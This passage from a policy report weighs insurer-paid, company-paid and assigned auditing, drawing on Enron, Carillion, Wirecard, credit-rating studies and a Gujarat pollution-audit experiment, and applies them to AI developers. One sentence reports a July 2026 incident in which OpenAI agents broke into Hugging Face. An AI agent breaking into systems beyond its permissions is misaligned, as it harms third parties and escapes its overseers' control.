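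Weil supports his argument with the history of two American testing bodies. Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies products such as electrical goods, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people a product might hurt are usually the ones who buy it, so buyers care about the certificate. Many of the people an AI system could harm are not its customers, so he does not expect testing paid for by developers to work for AI.

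His other example is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on, among other things, how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Car insurers fund it because they pay for the crashes. The institute is a good example of independent testing, but it differs from Weil's plan because drivers buy the insurance, so a carmaker with a poor rating cannot switch to an insurer that would rate it more generously. The insurers also fund the institute together, so it is closer to a pooled fund run by insurers. An AI testing body that all insurers had to support and use would follow this example more closely than separate evaluators hired by competing insurers.

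### Financial statement insurance

In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, Ronen first proposed having an insurer hire the auditor as a remedy for weak audits of company accounts. In the version he published in 2006, the company no longer appoints or pays the auditor.

1. The company asks an insurer to cover investors against losses from misleading accounts. An expert reviews the company for the insurer, which offers a maximum amount of cover and a premium.
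2. Shareholders vote for the maximum, for the amount that management recommends, or for no insurance.
3. The insurer appoints and pays the auditor, who plans the audit together with the expert.
4. If the auditor approves the accounts without reservations, the policy takes effect. Otherwise there is no cover unless the company negotiates new terms, which the public can see.
5. The auditor's published opinion states the cover and the premium, so that investors can compare companies.

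If the accounts turn out to be misleading, an organisation chosen in advance files a claim on behalf of investors, and an independent expert calculates the loss. Ronen would also let the company pick its auditor from the insurer's list, since the company knows best what expertise the audit requires. He expects the auditor to stay loyal to the insurer rather than the company, because the insurer could take away many clients at once.

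*Financial Statements Insurance*, by Dontoh, Ronen and Sarath, tests the idea in a mathematical model in which managers gain personally when their company raises money. If the gain is large enough, managers under the present system choose the least reliable accounts possible. If companies instead buy insurance and publish the premium, they all choose the most reliable accounts, because a high premium would reveal unreliable ones. This result assumes that the auditor tells the insurer the truth.

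The benefit disappears if the company buys insurance but still hires the auditor. It can then get a low premium by inducing the auditor to give the insurer a flattering report. The insurer can charge more once the truth comes out, but by then the company has raised its money. When the insurer hires the auditor, the auditor again has an incentive to be accurate. The company bears the cost of the audit in every version of the model, so the model supports changing who hires the auditor even if the company still pays. The model assumes that insurers compete perfectly and that lawsuits usually reveal the true quality of the accounts later.

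Ronen's scheme depends on investors, who pay less for shares in a company with a high insurance premium because they expect to bear the loss if its accounts are false. Bystanders cannot put similar pressure on an AI developer, so its insurance would have to be compulsory, whereas Ronen's scheme lets shareholders decline insurance.

Ronen is confident that insurers have enough capital partly because he expects companies to insure only the expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year that misleading accounts will cost investors 1 billion dollars. The company would buy 20 million dollars of cover, so investors would recover 2% of their loss. The insurer would expect to pay out only 400,000 dollars a year, which gives it little reason to pay for a thorough audit. Cover for the whole billion would raise the expected payout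 to 20 million dollars a year and justify a much better audit, but the insurer would need fifty times as much capital behind the policy.

### Losses beyond the insurer's capital

Weil concedes that his plan does not cover the most extreme risks. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and accepts that no private insurer could insure against an AI catastrophe of that size. An insurer that would go bankrupt in any case has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

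To see the effect on the premium, suppose an insurer can pay at most 10 billion dollars. A careful developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster, and a careless one has a 1% chance. The table shows how much the carelessness costs society and how much it costs the insurer.

| Size of the disaster | Extra expected harm per year | Extra expected cost to the insurer per year |
|---|---|---|
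| 1 billion dollars | 9 million | 9 million |
| 10 billion dollars | 90 million | 90 million |
| 1 trillion dollars | 9 billion | 90 million |

For the largest disaster, the careless developer's higher premium would reflect only 1% of the extra harm. The insurer would still care how likely a disaster was, but not whether it cost 10 billion or 1 trillion dollars, so it would have no reason to pay an auditor to check precautions that only limit the damage. If the law required less than 10 billion dollars of cover, the premium would reflect even less of the harm.

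One of Weil's remedies is to make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. Its main attraction is that it could work even if no disaster ever happened. But somebody has to be able to recognise a false assessment, and Weil's plan was supposed to spare the government from needing that expertise. Without competent readers, the insurer is again in the position of an auditor that nobody checks.

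He also suggests making every frontier developer liable for part of any catastrophe that one of them causes. American nuclear operators already share the cost of accidents in this way. If five developers had assets of $100 billion each, victims could recover up to $500 billion instead of $100 billion. The developer that caused the disaster would be bankrupt either way, so its own incentive to prevent one would not improve. Its competitors would want it to undergo a strict audit, but that would help only if the law let them see the results or insist on more tests. All five would also want to persuade a court that none of them was at fault.

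Weil's third remedy is a public backstop like the American terrorism insurance programme, in which the government shares extreme losses. Total payouts under that programme cannot exceed 100 billion dollars a year, but Congress could set a higher limit for AI. A backstop would help victims, but it would not make insurers stricter, because taxpayers would bear the extra losses. It might also make developers more careless. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the prospect of a government bailout among the things that weaken a company's incentive to take care. The government could charge riskier developers more for the backstop, but it would then have to assess the risk itself.

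His most promising idea is to punish near misses. When a developer almost caused a catastrophe, courts would award extra damages based on the harm it narrowly avoided. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) similarly proposes strict liability, backed by compulsory insurance, for events that easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Near misses are more frequent than catastrophes and usually leave the company solvent, so the penalties could affect its decisions. But the penalties also give the developer a reason to hide a near miss. If the policy covers the damages, the insurer has the same reason and may not want its auditor to look too closely after the event.

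Finally, Weil argues that the precautions against ordinary harm are largely the same ones that prevent catastrophes. He cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which involved weak safeguards and poor containment that could also lead to something far worse. His argument is convincing for security and monitoring, but less so for a costly precaution against a single rare danger, such as delaying a model's release for months to test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. An insurer worried mainly about frequent claims would give little credit for such a precaution.

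### Do insurers monitor in practice?

Insurance reduces a company's incentive to be careful because the insurer pays for part of the harm, a problem economists call moral hazard. Compulsory insurance makes the public safer only if the insurer's monitoring more than offsets this effect, and scholars disagree about how often it does.

*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that private insurers are better than government at gathering and using some of the information that safety rules require. One of the better examples is underground fuel tanks in Michigan. When a change in the law forced owners to switch from government to private insurance, premiums began to depend on each owner's risk and record, and accidents fell by more than 20%. But the government scheme had not priced risk in the same way, so the example shows the value of good pricing more than the value of insurance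 itself. Leaks from tanks are also common enough for insurers to learn what causes them.

Trout collects examples that support the sceptics. Some insurers have underpriced risks to win market share or failed to coordinate with one another. Others have encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. Hiding information is the most troubling of these practices for an audit. An insurer loses money when a court holds its client responsible, so it may gain as much from keeping evidence out of court as from preventing the harm.

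Trout, who works for a company that insures AI but says it did not fund the research, still thinks insurance could make frontier AI safer if the law shaped the market carefully. Weil would concentrate on the harms that insurers can comfortably cover. Trout wants a narrow requirement for catastrophic risks, arguing that customers and competitors already push companies to avoid many ordinary accidents. Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer for the few major developers, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders). The law would bar developers from setting up their own insurance companies, since a developer that did so would in effect be paying its own auditor.

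If a single insurer covered all developers, they could not shop for a lenient one. A mutual insurer would also give each developer a reason to want strict audits of the others, because they would all share the losses. But the developers would own the mutual, and they would all save money if standards were low for everyone. They could also keep the cover so small that none had much to lose. The law would have to set the amount of cover, and people from outside the industry would have to control the choice of auditors, as they would in a pooled fund.

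## What company-paid financial audits and credit ratings show

Every alternative to company-paid audits is meant to address the same concern, that auditors will go easy on clients whose money they depend on. For decades, companies have paid the financial auditors and credit rating agencies that assess them, so the record of those firms is the best test of this concern. Comparisons of large numbers of their verdicts are less well known than their failures but are better evidence.

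### Arthur Andersen at Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in late 2001. It had used partnerships, some run by its finance chief, to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen 25 million dollars for auditing and, as the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported, another 27 million for consulting.

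A committee of Enron's board investigated the company's partnership deals and published its conclusions in *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, the committee found that the deals had inflated a year's reported earnings by almost 1 billion dollars, and that Enron's auditor, Andersen, had not told the board about its worries over the company's controls on them. CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) reports that Andersen had earned 5.7 million dollars in fees connected with its advice on how to account for the partnerships. Andersen was therefore auditing accounting treatments it had helped to design.

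Andersen listed high-priority reporting risks for Enron's audit committee in May 1999 and May 2000, according to presentations in the exhibits to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 107-511*. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, and someone noted that the fees could reach 100 million dollars a year. The partners kept Enron. An internal email from the same month suggests doubts about what Enron was disclosing, but a week later a partner told the audit committee that Andersen had reviewed the disclosures and would sign off. Enron also complained about Carl Bass, a technical specialist at Andersen who had objected to some of its accounting, and Andersen took him off Enron's work.

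Andersen (2002) replied that poor decisions by Enron's executives and board had brought the company down. Those decisions probably did cause the collapse, but they don't explain why Andersen reassured the audit committee. Incompetence doesn't explain it either, since Andersen had identified the risks. The client's money is the best explanation, and the removal of Bass shows that a client can use its power without dismissing the firm. Nobody can say how much of the pressure came from the consulting work and how much from the audit fee, because losing Enron would have cost Andersen both. Rick Antle, the Yale professor who co-wrote the profession's 1997 report on independence, told the Los Angeles Times that it was too early to say whether the fees had influenced Andersen, but he also said, "If you tell your client 'no' too many times, you don't have a client."

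Enron brought in less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so on DeAngelo's theory the risk of losing other clients should have kept the firm honest. Those clients did leave once the scandal broke. Andersen went out of business and 28,000 people lost their jobs, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*. Prosecutors had also charged the firm with destroying Enron documents, so its collapse is an imperfect measure of how clients punish a lax auditor. But it shows that even an enormous penalty can fail to deter. The partners who handled Enron would have lost their best client at once if they had refused to sign, and they evidently thought the firm's collapse too unlikely to worry about.

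### KPMG at Carillion

Carillion built and serviced British roads, hospitals and schools. In March 2017 KPMG approved its 2016 accounts without reservations. By September the company had announced expected losses of £1.045 billion, mostly on contracts, and in January 2018 it went into liquidation. *Carillion* (2018), a joint report by two House of Commons committees, calculates that this write-down equalled the previous seven years' profits. Carillion had paid KPMG £29 million over 19 years, and KPMG never qualified its audit opinion. The report calls KPMG "complicit" in the company's accounting.

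Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), found many warning signs in KPMG's files on its audit of Carillion. The FRC's *Summary of Findings in Decision 1* describes a "downside scenario" in which KPMG estimated a possible loss of more than 250 million pounds on a group of risky contracts. KPMG nevertheless accepted provisions of 50.1 million pounds for the whole portfolio. KPMG's pension specialists thought Carillion's assumptions were at "the extreme weak limit", and more central ones would have added at least 200 million pounds to the pension liability. One customer claimed that Carillion had falsified records of its services, and a separate KPMG team had done work that supported the allegation. The audit team knew this but did not properly address the threat to its independence.

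The audit was also badly run. KPMG staff completed some procedures more than six weeks after the firm had signed the report, and recorded them as finished on time. The partner in charge, Peter Meehan, sometimes had his team record that he had reviewed papers without making sure he had.

The FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG LLP, KPMG Audit plc and two former partners* (2023) says Carillion was "a very important client" for KPMG and key members of the audit team, which put their objectivity at risk. The FRC found a lack of objectivity in four instances and a lack of integrity in one, but considered most of the breaches unintentional. This fits the unconscious bias that Bazerman and his colleagues describe better than it fits bribery. KPMG's specialists spotted the problems, but the people closest to the client discounted them. Consulting income is a weaker explanation than at Enron. The threat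 of dismissal may have mattered, but the FRC did not have to show that it did, and KPMG had audited Carillion for 19 years, so the team could have become loyal without any threat.

The Carillion case also allows a rough comparison of penalties with audit fees. The FRC fined KPMG 30 million pounds over the audits but cut this to 21 million because KPMG cooperated. The FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG and others in connection with Regenersis & Carillion audits* describes a separate case, in which KPMG staff gave the FRC's inspectors false and misleading documents about the audits of Carillion and another client, Regenersis. Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers, gives the fine in that case as 20 million pounds, reduced to 14.4 million. KPMG paid 35.4 million pounds in total, more than it had earned from 19 years of auditing Carillion and about 23 times the average yearly fee.

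The invented example in this report's opening section assumed a 5% chance of being caught, so the penalty had to exceed 20 times the yearly fee. The Carillion fines would just have been enough. With a 2% chance, the penalty would have to exceed 50 times the fee. The MPs found that the FRC had noticed concerns in Carillion's accounts in 2015 but had not followed them up, and the fines came only after the company had failed. KPMG also settled a claim from the liquidators for an undisclosed sum, which may have been larger than the fines.

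### EY at Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, became insolvent in June 2020 after disclosing that half its revenue and 1.9 billion euros of its cash did not exist. EY had audited it for about a decade and given it clean opinions, though the press had raised doubts about its accounts since 2015. For several years EY relied on an outside trustee's paperwork as evidence of cash that Wirecard claimed to hold at a bank in Singapore, without confirming it with the bank.

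Germany's audit regulator, the Auditor Oversight Body (2023), found breaches of professional duty in EY's audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined EY 500,000 euros and five auditors between 23,000 and 300,000 euros each, and it banned the firm for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies, banks and similar businesses. EY could keep its existing clients, but some large ones turned away from it, including Commerzbank, KfW and DWS, according to Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*.

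Of these cases, Wirecard is the weakest evidence that payment by the client leads to bad audits. The regulator's statement does not mention EY's fees. The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023) reports that the regulator reached no formal decision on whether EY acted with intent or negligence. Poor work is the simplest explanation, because writing to a bank is a basic audit step and an auditor trying to protect a client for years would be unlikely to count on a 1.9 billion euro hole staying hidden. Long familiarity may have made EY too ready to accept the trustee's papers, but an auditor appointed by a public body could have made the same mistake.

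### Why scandals give no rate

These cases show that company-paid auditors can fail badly, but not how often they do or whether auditors paid by someone else would fail less. If auditors are too lenient in 200 of 10,000 audits and 5% of those failures come to light, the public sees ten scandals. It would also see ten if auditors were too lenient in only 20 audits and half of those failures came to light. The public doesn't see the audits in which an auditor made a client correct its figures.

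A list of scandals also can't show whether audits fail more often when the company hires the auditor, because every large listed company in these countries hires its own.

Regulators also inspect audits of companies that have not collapsed. In June 2025, the FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG LLP and Nick Plumb* (2025) covered a breach of independence rules at Carr's Group, which was still trading. The PCAOB, America's audit regulator, found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Because inspectors usually pick audits they expect to be risky, these figures probably overstate the share of all audits that are deficient. They are also weak evidence of auditors' motives, and an auditor who gathered too little evidence may still have given the right opinion.

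### Consulting fees and corrected accounts

A better test compares many companies that pay their auditors different amounts. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) examined American companies that had restated their accounts, meaning they had corrected figures already published. It compared the fees these companies paid between 1995 and 2000 with the fees paid by similar companies that had not restated. The fee data came from six of the seven largest audit firms (Kinney and colleagues, 2003, letter to the SEC).

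If consulting fees made auditors more lenient, companies that paid more of them should have restated their accounts more often. Kinney and colleagues found no significant link between restatements and fees for designing financial computer systems or for internal auditing, but they found some link for a miscellaneous group of unspecified services. Companies that paid their auditor more for tax advice restated less often, which suggests that auditors learn things about a company from tax work that improve the audit.

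The design has two weaknesses. Companies restate their accounts only when someone discovers an error, so a lenient auditor whose client never gets caught counts as a good one. Companies also decide how much advice to buy, and well-run ones may prefer to get their tax advice from their auditor. Either weakness could hide a modest effect, though not necessarily a large one.

*The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023), a later review of the research, also found no clear proof that non-audit services harm actual audit quality. The research does show that people trust an audit less when the auditor earns a lot from other work, though tax advice causes less concern. An audit that nobody trusts fails at part of its job even if the verdict is right, so limits on these services can be worthwhile without proof that they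 bias the verdict.

All of these companies, like those Reynolds and Francis studied, hired and paid their own auditors, so the studies can show only whether another source of income makes matters worse.

### Whether companies can shop for an opinion

Chow and Rice (1982), in *Qualified Audit Opinions and Auditor Switching*, found that American companies were more likely to change auditors after receiving a qualified opinion, one in which the auditor expresses reservations about the accounts. Those that changed were no more likely to get a clean opinion the next year than those that stayed. This comparison may understate companies' influence over their auditors, because companies that change auditors may be in worse shape than those that don't, and some companies stay because their auditor has given in to them.

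Lennox (2000), in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, dealt with this by estimating which opinion each British company in his sample would have received if it had made the opposite choice about whether to change auditors. He found that companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often. This supports the view that companies shop for opinions, both by keeping lenient auditors and by looking for new ones, but the result depends on how well his statistical model predicts opinions that nobody gave. Together the studies suggest that shopping happens, but that a change of auditor, such as X's between its first two audits under the Digital Services Act, proves little on its own.

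### When the borrower pays for its rating

Evidence from credit ratings is stronger because researchers can often compare two agencies' ratings of the same bond and can later check whether the borrower defaulted.

Until the early 1970s, investors paid for ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P also charged them, its ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, and the gap disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. The increase lowered the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, which saved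 an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in 1974.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) instead attributes the higher ratings after this switch to inside information, because issuers tell more to an agency they have hired. It gives evidence that a higher rating from an issuer-paid agency predicted higher future profits, and that issuer-paid agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to investor-paid agencies. Defaults are a good test of ratings, so this finding seriously challenges the view that issuer payment simply corrupts them. But better information should help with every bond, so it doesn't readily explain why S&P's ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was strongest. Issuer payment may have both improved agencies' information and biased their ratings.

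Evidence from India points more clearly towards a conflict of interest. In 2010 India's securities regulator made rating agencies disclose which issuers also bought other services from them, such as risk management or consulting. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2015) used these disclosures to compare different agencies' ratings of the same company in the same year. Agencies that sold a company other services rated it 0.3 notches higher on average (one notch is a single step on the scale, such as from A to A+). The gap was larger when the agency earned more from those services. Among companies with the same rating, those that bought other services defaulted more often in the following year, so the higher ratings did not reflect favourable information that only the agency had.

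*Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studies loans whose interest rate rises automatically if the borrower's rating falls. Disney had a $2.25 billion loan of this type in 2005. A cut from A+ to A would have cost it nothing, while a cut from A to A- could have added $225,000 a year in interest. The paper uses such differences to test whether agencies avoid the downgrades that hurt their clients most. When the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in a given quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, or 26% below the average. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients.

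Herpfer and Maturana then tested other explanations for the result. They compared the same loan at different times, so the kind of company that takes out such loans can't account for it. The effect also held when commodity prices fell sharply, which damaged some borrowers too visibly for them to hide it. It stayed about the same from 2001 to 2016, although S&P and Moody's had each settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage products and had promised to do better.

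The study also found that the banks making the loans protected themselves by charging an interest margin about 6% higher where the conflict of interest was larger. They also sold these loans on more often, and the investors who bought them lost out because they did not demand the same compensation. Users who understand an auditor's conflict of interest can allow for it, but those who most need the audit usually can't do this.

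*Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) found that Moody's was slower to recognise the risk of default than Rapid Ratings, which its subscribers pay, and ranked borrowers less accurately, after allowing for Moody's reluctance to change its ratings often. But *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* (Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis, 2019) found that the lead of investor-paid agencies weakened after American reforms began in 2002, and that each type's ratings then helped to predict the other's. Having investors pay also has its own problems, because investors want particular ratings too. In an experiment in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants gave higher ratings when an important client had bet on the rated company's success, and lower ones when it had bet on its failure. The bias shrank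 when the company's investors were sophisticated.

Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that agencies inflate ratings to win business but argues that barring issuers from choosing and paying them would not be enough to make ratings accurate. He is right that agencies would still need an incentive to be accurate. The abandoned plan to assign credit rating agencies would have partly provided one by sending more work to agencies whose past ratings had been accurate.

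Company payment probably biases credit ratings more than ordinary financial audits. A rating is a forecast on a fine scale, so an agency can raise it by a notch without saying anything provably false. By contrast, a court can recognise the mistake when an auditor approves invented cash. An auditor who judges whether a platform's measures against systemic risk are good enough is more like a rating agency, because the judgement leaves plenty of room to be slightly lenient.

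### American safeguards after Enron

In July 2002, while the House and Senate had rival reform bills, the Congressional Research Service (2002) singled out the question of whether Andersen's consulting had compromised its independence. That month Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bans audit firms from selling their audit clients services such as bookkeeping, financial systems design or outsourced internal auditing, but allows tax advice if the audit committee approves. Kinney and colleagues found no significant link between restatements and either systems design or internal auditing services, so their results support the tax exception better than the ban.

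The Act also requires a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, to appoint, pay and oversee the auditor. The committee's members may take no other fees from the company. This shifts three of the six powers described at the start of this report from managers to directors, but keeps them within the company. Enron already had an audit committee, chaired by a former accounting professor, and Andersen had shown it the list of risks. A committee can protect an auditor who wants to report problems, but it can't make a reluctant auditor report them.

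The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must change every five years, but the firm still has a financial interest in keeping the client.

The biggest change was the creation of the PCAOB, which ended the profession's long practice of policing itself. The PCAOB registers audit firms, sets standards, and can fine firms or bar them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The compulsory fees described earlier fund it, and the SEC appoints its members. In the earlier condition, the PCAOB raises *p*, the chance of being caught.

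Audit firms have tried to get around inspectors. KPMG's staff in Britain gave the FRC false documents, and KPMG in the United States hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. The SEC fined the US firm $50 million in 2019. These efforts suggest that inspections matter to the firm. They also show why an inspector has to keep its choice of audits secret and restrict where its staff can work next.

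The PCAOB also has political opponents, and its levy has not protected it from the SEC, which appoints its leaders. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The final law kept the PCAOB, but its chair left that July at the request of the SEC's new chairman.

### Europe's limits on tenure and fees

EU Regulation 537/2014 has applied since June 2016 to audits of listed companies, banks and insurers. It limits the auditor's financial stake more directly than American law does.

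- A company must change its audit firm after ten years. Member states may allow up to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or 24 if it hires two audit firms jointly. The old firm may not return for four years.
- Permitted non-audit services may not earn the auditor more than 70% of its average audit fee over the previous three years. The regulation bans other services outright, including much tax advice.
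- If a single client provides more than 15% of an audit firm's income for three years running, the firm must tell the client's audit committee and discuss safeguards with it. The committee may let the arrangement continue, but for no more than two further years.

If Andersen's audit fee from Enron had averaged 25 million dollars, the cap would have limited its fees for other work to 17.5 million instead of 27 million. Andersen would still have earned over 40 million dollars a year from Enron. The 15% rule would not have applied, because Enron was too small a part of Andersen's total business.

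Under the limit on tenure, Carillion could have kept KPMG for all 19 years if its government allowed extensions and the company held a tender after the tenth year. EY's faulty audits of Wirecard began before EY had audited the company for ten full years. Germany has since abolished the extension, but a shorter maximum would not by itself have made an auditor check directly with the bank in Singapore.

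### Does changing the firm help?

Rotation is meant to bring in an auditor with a new perspective and to limit the future fees each auditor can expect from the client, but every new auditor has to learn about the company from scratch. Opponents add that a new auditor has to rely on the company's explanations when it knows the least and is easiest to mislead.

*An Experimental Investigation of Retention and Rotation Requirements* (Dopuch, King and Schwartz, 2001) supported the theory in a laboratory experiment. Participants acted as managers or auditors under rules that required rotation, required managers to keep the auditor for some time, required both, or required neither. Auditors were less willing to slant their reports towards the manager when rotation was required. Where the rules allowed it, many managers kept the same auditor for a long time, and those auditors reported more favourably.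 But managers in these long relationships also made larger investments, so some of the trust between them was productive.

Italy has the longest experience with mandatory rotation, which it has required since 1975. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that new auditors worked 17% more hours than normal in their first year but charged 16% less. Higher fees in later years more than made up for the discount. Rotation therefore brought back the low-balling DeAngelo described. Measures of the quality of companies' reported earnings were also lower in a new auditor's first three years than afterwards. Outgoing auditors showed no sign of cutting their hours in their last year.

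Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, studied a period when Italian companies appointed auditors for three-year terms, renewable twice. Auditors were strictest about their clients' accounts in the third and final term, when they could not be renewed again. Their growing knowledge of the company could explain some of this, but it is also what one would expect if the hope of renewal had made them more lenient in earlier terms.

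The EU's experience since 2016 is harder to interpret because the regulation introduced rotation, the fee cap and the service ban together, so researchers cannot easily separate their effects. Transitional rules also let companies with very long-standing auditors wait until 2020, during the pandemic, and many others until 2023. A shortage of suitable firms can also limit rotation. The House of Commons report on Carillion shows that KPMG was the external auditor, Deloitte the internal auditor and EY the adviser on a rescue, while PwC had advised the company, its pension schemes and the government. Such a company may have no firm to rotate to until it gives up some of its advisers.

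The United States considered requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, but dropped the idea. In August 2011 the PCAOB asked for comments on it, noting that the 100 largest companies had kept their auditors for 28 years on average. Most of the several hundred replies opposed rotation. Companies and audit firms objected to the cost and the loss of auditors' knowledge of their clients. In 2003 Congress's audit office had reported that large audit firms expected rotation to raise first-year audit costs by more than 20%. The House voted in 2013 to forbid the PCAOB from requiring rotation. The Senate never passed the bill, but the PCAOB had given up the project by early 2014. The concern about cost was reasonable, but the audit firms that wrote many of the letters also stood to lose clients they had held for decades.

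### A maximum term is not a fixed term

Most of this argument concerns maximum terms, which limit how long an auditor may stay but still let the company decline to reappoint a strict auditor after a single year. A fixed term guarantees the auditor the work for a set period, whatever it reports, and then requires it to leave.

In the opening section's example, each year of future work at stake adds 5 million euros to the penalty needed to make honesty more profitable than dishonesty. The table shows the penalty needed, in millions of euros, under three rules that all end after nine years.

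| Year of the unwelcome verdict | Nine-year maximum, company may dismiss every year | Three-year terms, renewable twice | Single nine-year term, no dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 4 | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum term removes the pressure only at the very end and has almost no effect in the early years. The renewable terms follow Italy's former pattern, in which the last three years are free of pressure. Dopuch and his colleagues' rule that only required managers to keep the auditor resembles such a renewable contract, because the manager could still reward a friendly auditor when the guaranteed period ended. Italy has since moved to the last column, giving audit firms a single nine-year appointment that the company can end early only for good cause.

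A fixed term does not remove every incentive to go easy on the company. The zeros hold only if the auditor expects no consulting work or jobs from the company afterwards, and they leave out the auditor's prospects with other companies. A firm that must replace all its clients every nine years has to keep winning tenders, and a reputation for leniency will help it do so if companies prefer lenient auditors. If the company alone decides what counts as good cause for dismissal, it also keeps the power to dismiss the auditor.

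## Which matters most: who chooses, who pays or who checks

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 2009 the state's pollution regulator agreed to let researchers assign auditors to some factories while others went on hiring their own. The experiment gives the most direct evidence on whether auditors' findings change when the audited company neither chooses nor pays the auditor, although the researchers changed other things at the same time.

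### A scheme that nobody trusted

Gujarat has required annual audits of plants that are likely to pollute heavily since 1996, following an order of the state's High Court. Under the original scheme, the plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases. They sent their report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB).

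The scheme already had several of the safeguards that defenders of company-paid audits recommend. Audit teams needed a certificate, which they had to renew every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The GPCB could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

These rules did not produce honest audits. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the GPCB gave most of them only a formal review. Prices also suggested that the audits were poor. A plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, about 200 dollars, and the plants that later told the researchers what they had paid reported an average of 24,000. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. In a report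 for their funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers add that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or stopped auditing because they could not do it accurately at a profit.

### Four changes at once

The researchers listed small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, and picked half of them at random for a new system. They then removed plants that turned out not to need an audit, using the same criteria for both halves. Of the 473 plants that remained, 233 were in the treatment group, which followed the new rules. The other 240 formed the control group and went on hiring auditors as before. The new system differed in four ways:

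1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random from the certified firms that had volunteered. Firms with more teams received more plants.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool, which the researchers had filled with money raised for the study.
3. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
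4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

The auditors knew about the back-checks from the start, but in the first year the researchers announced no penalty for doing badly. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants. The researchers had not warned the auditors, so the results show how auditors reported when they expected nobody to repeat their measurements.

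### What the auditors reported

The legal limit for suspended particulate matter (dust and soot) in a plant's boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the control group, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of that limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the back-checkers reported 59%.

Readings can bunch below a limit for innocent reasons. A plant may clean its emissions just enough to comply, to save money, or a regulator may set the limit at a level most plants can narrowly meet. In either case, the back-checks would have bunched as well. The back-checkers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor trying only to protect dirty clients would have no reason to make clean ones look worse. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write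 down a narrow pass by default than to measure and document a very low reading.

Some of the gap between auditors and back-checkers could still come from the plants, which knew when the auditor was coming but not when the back-checkers were, and so could run their cleaning equipment only for the audit. But plants could do the same under the new system, where the gap shrank sharply.

| At the end of the second year | Plants that hired their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
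|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checkers' dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
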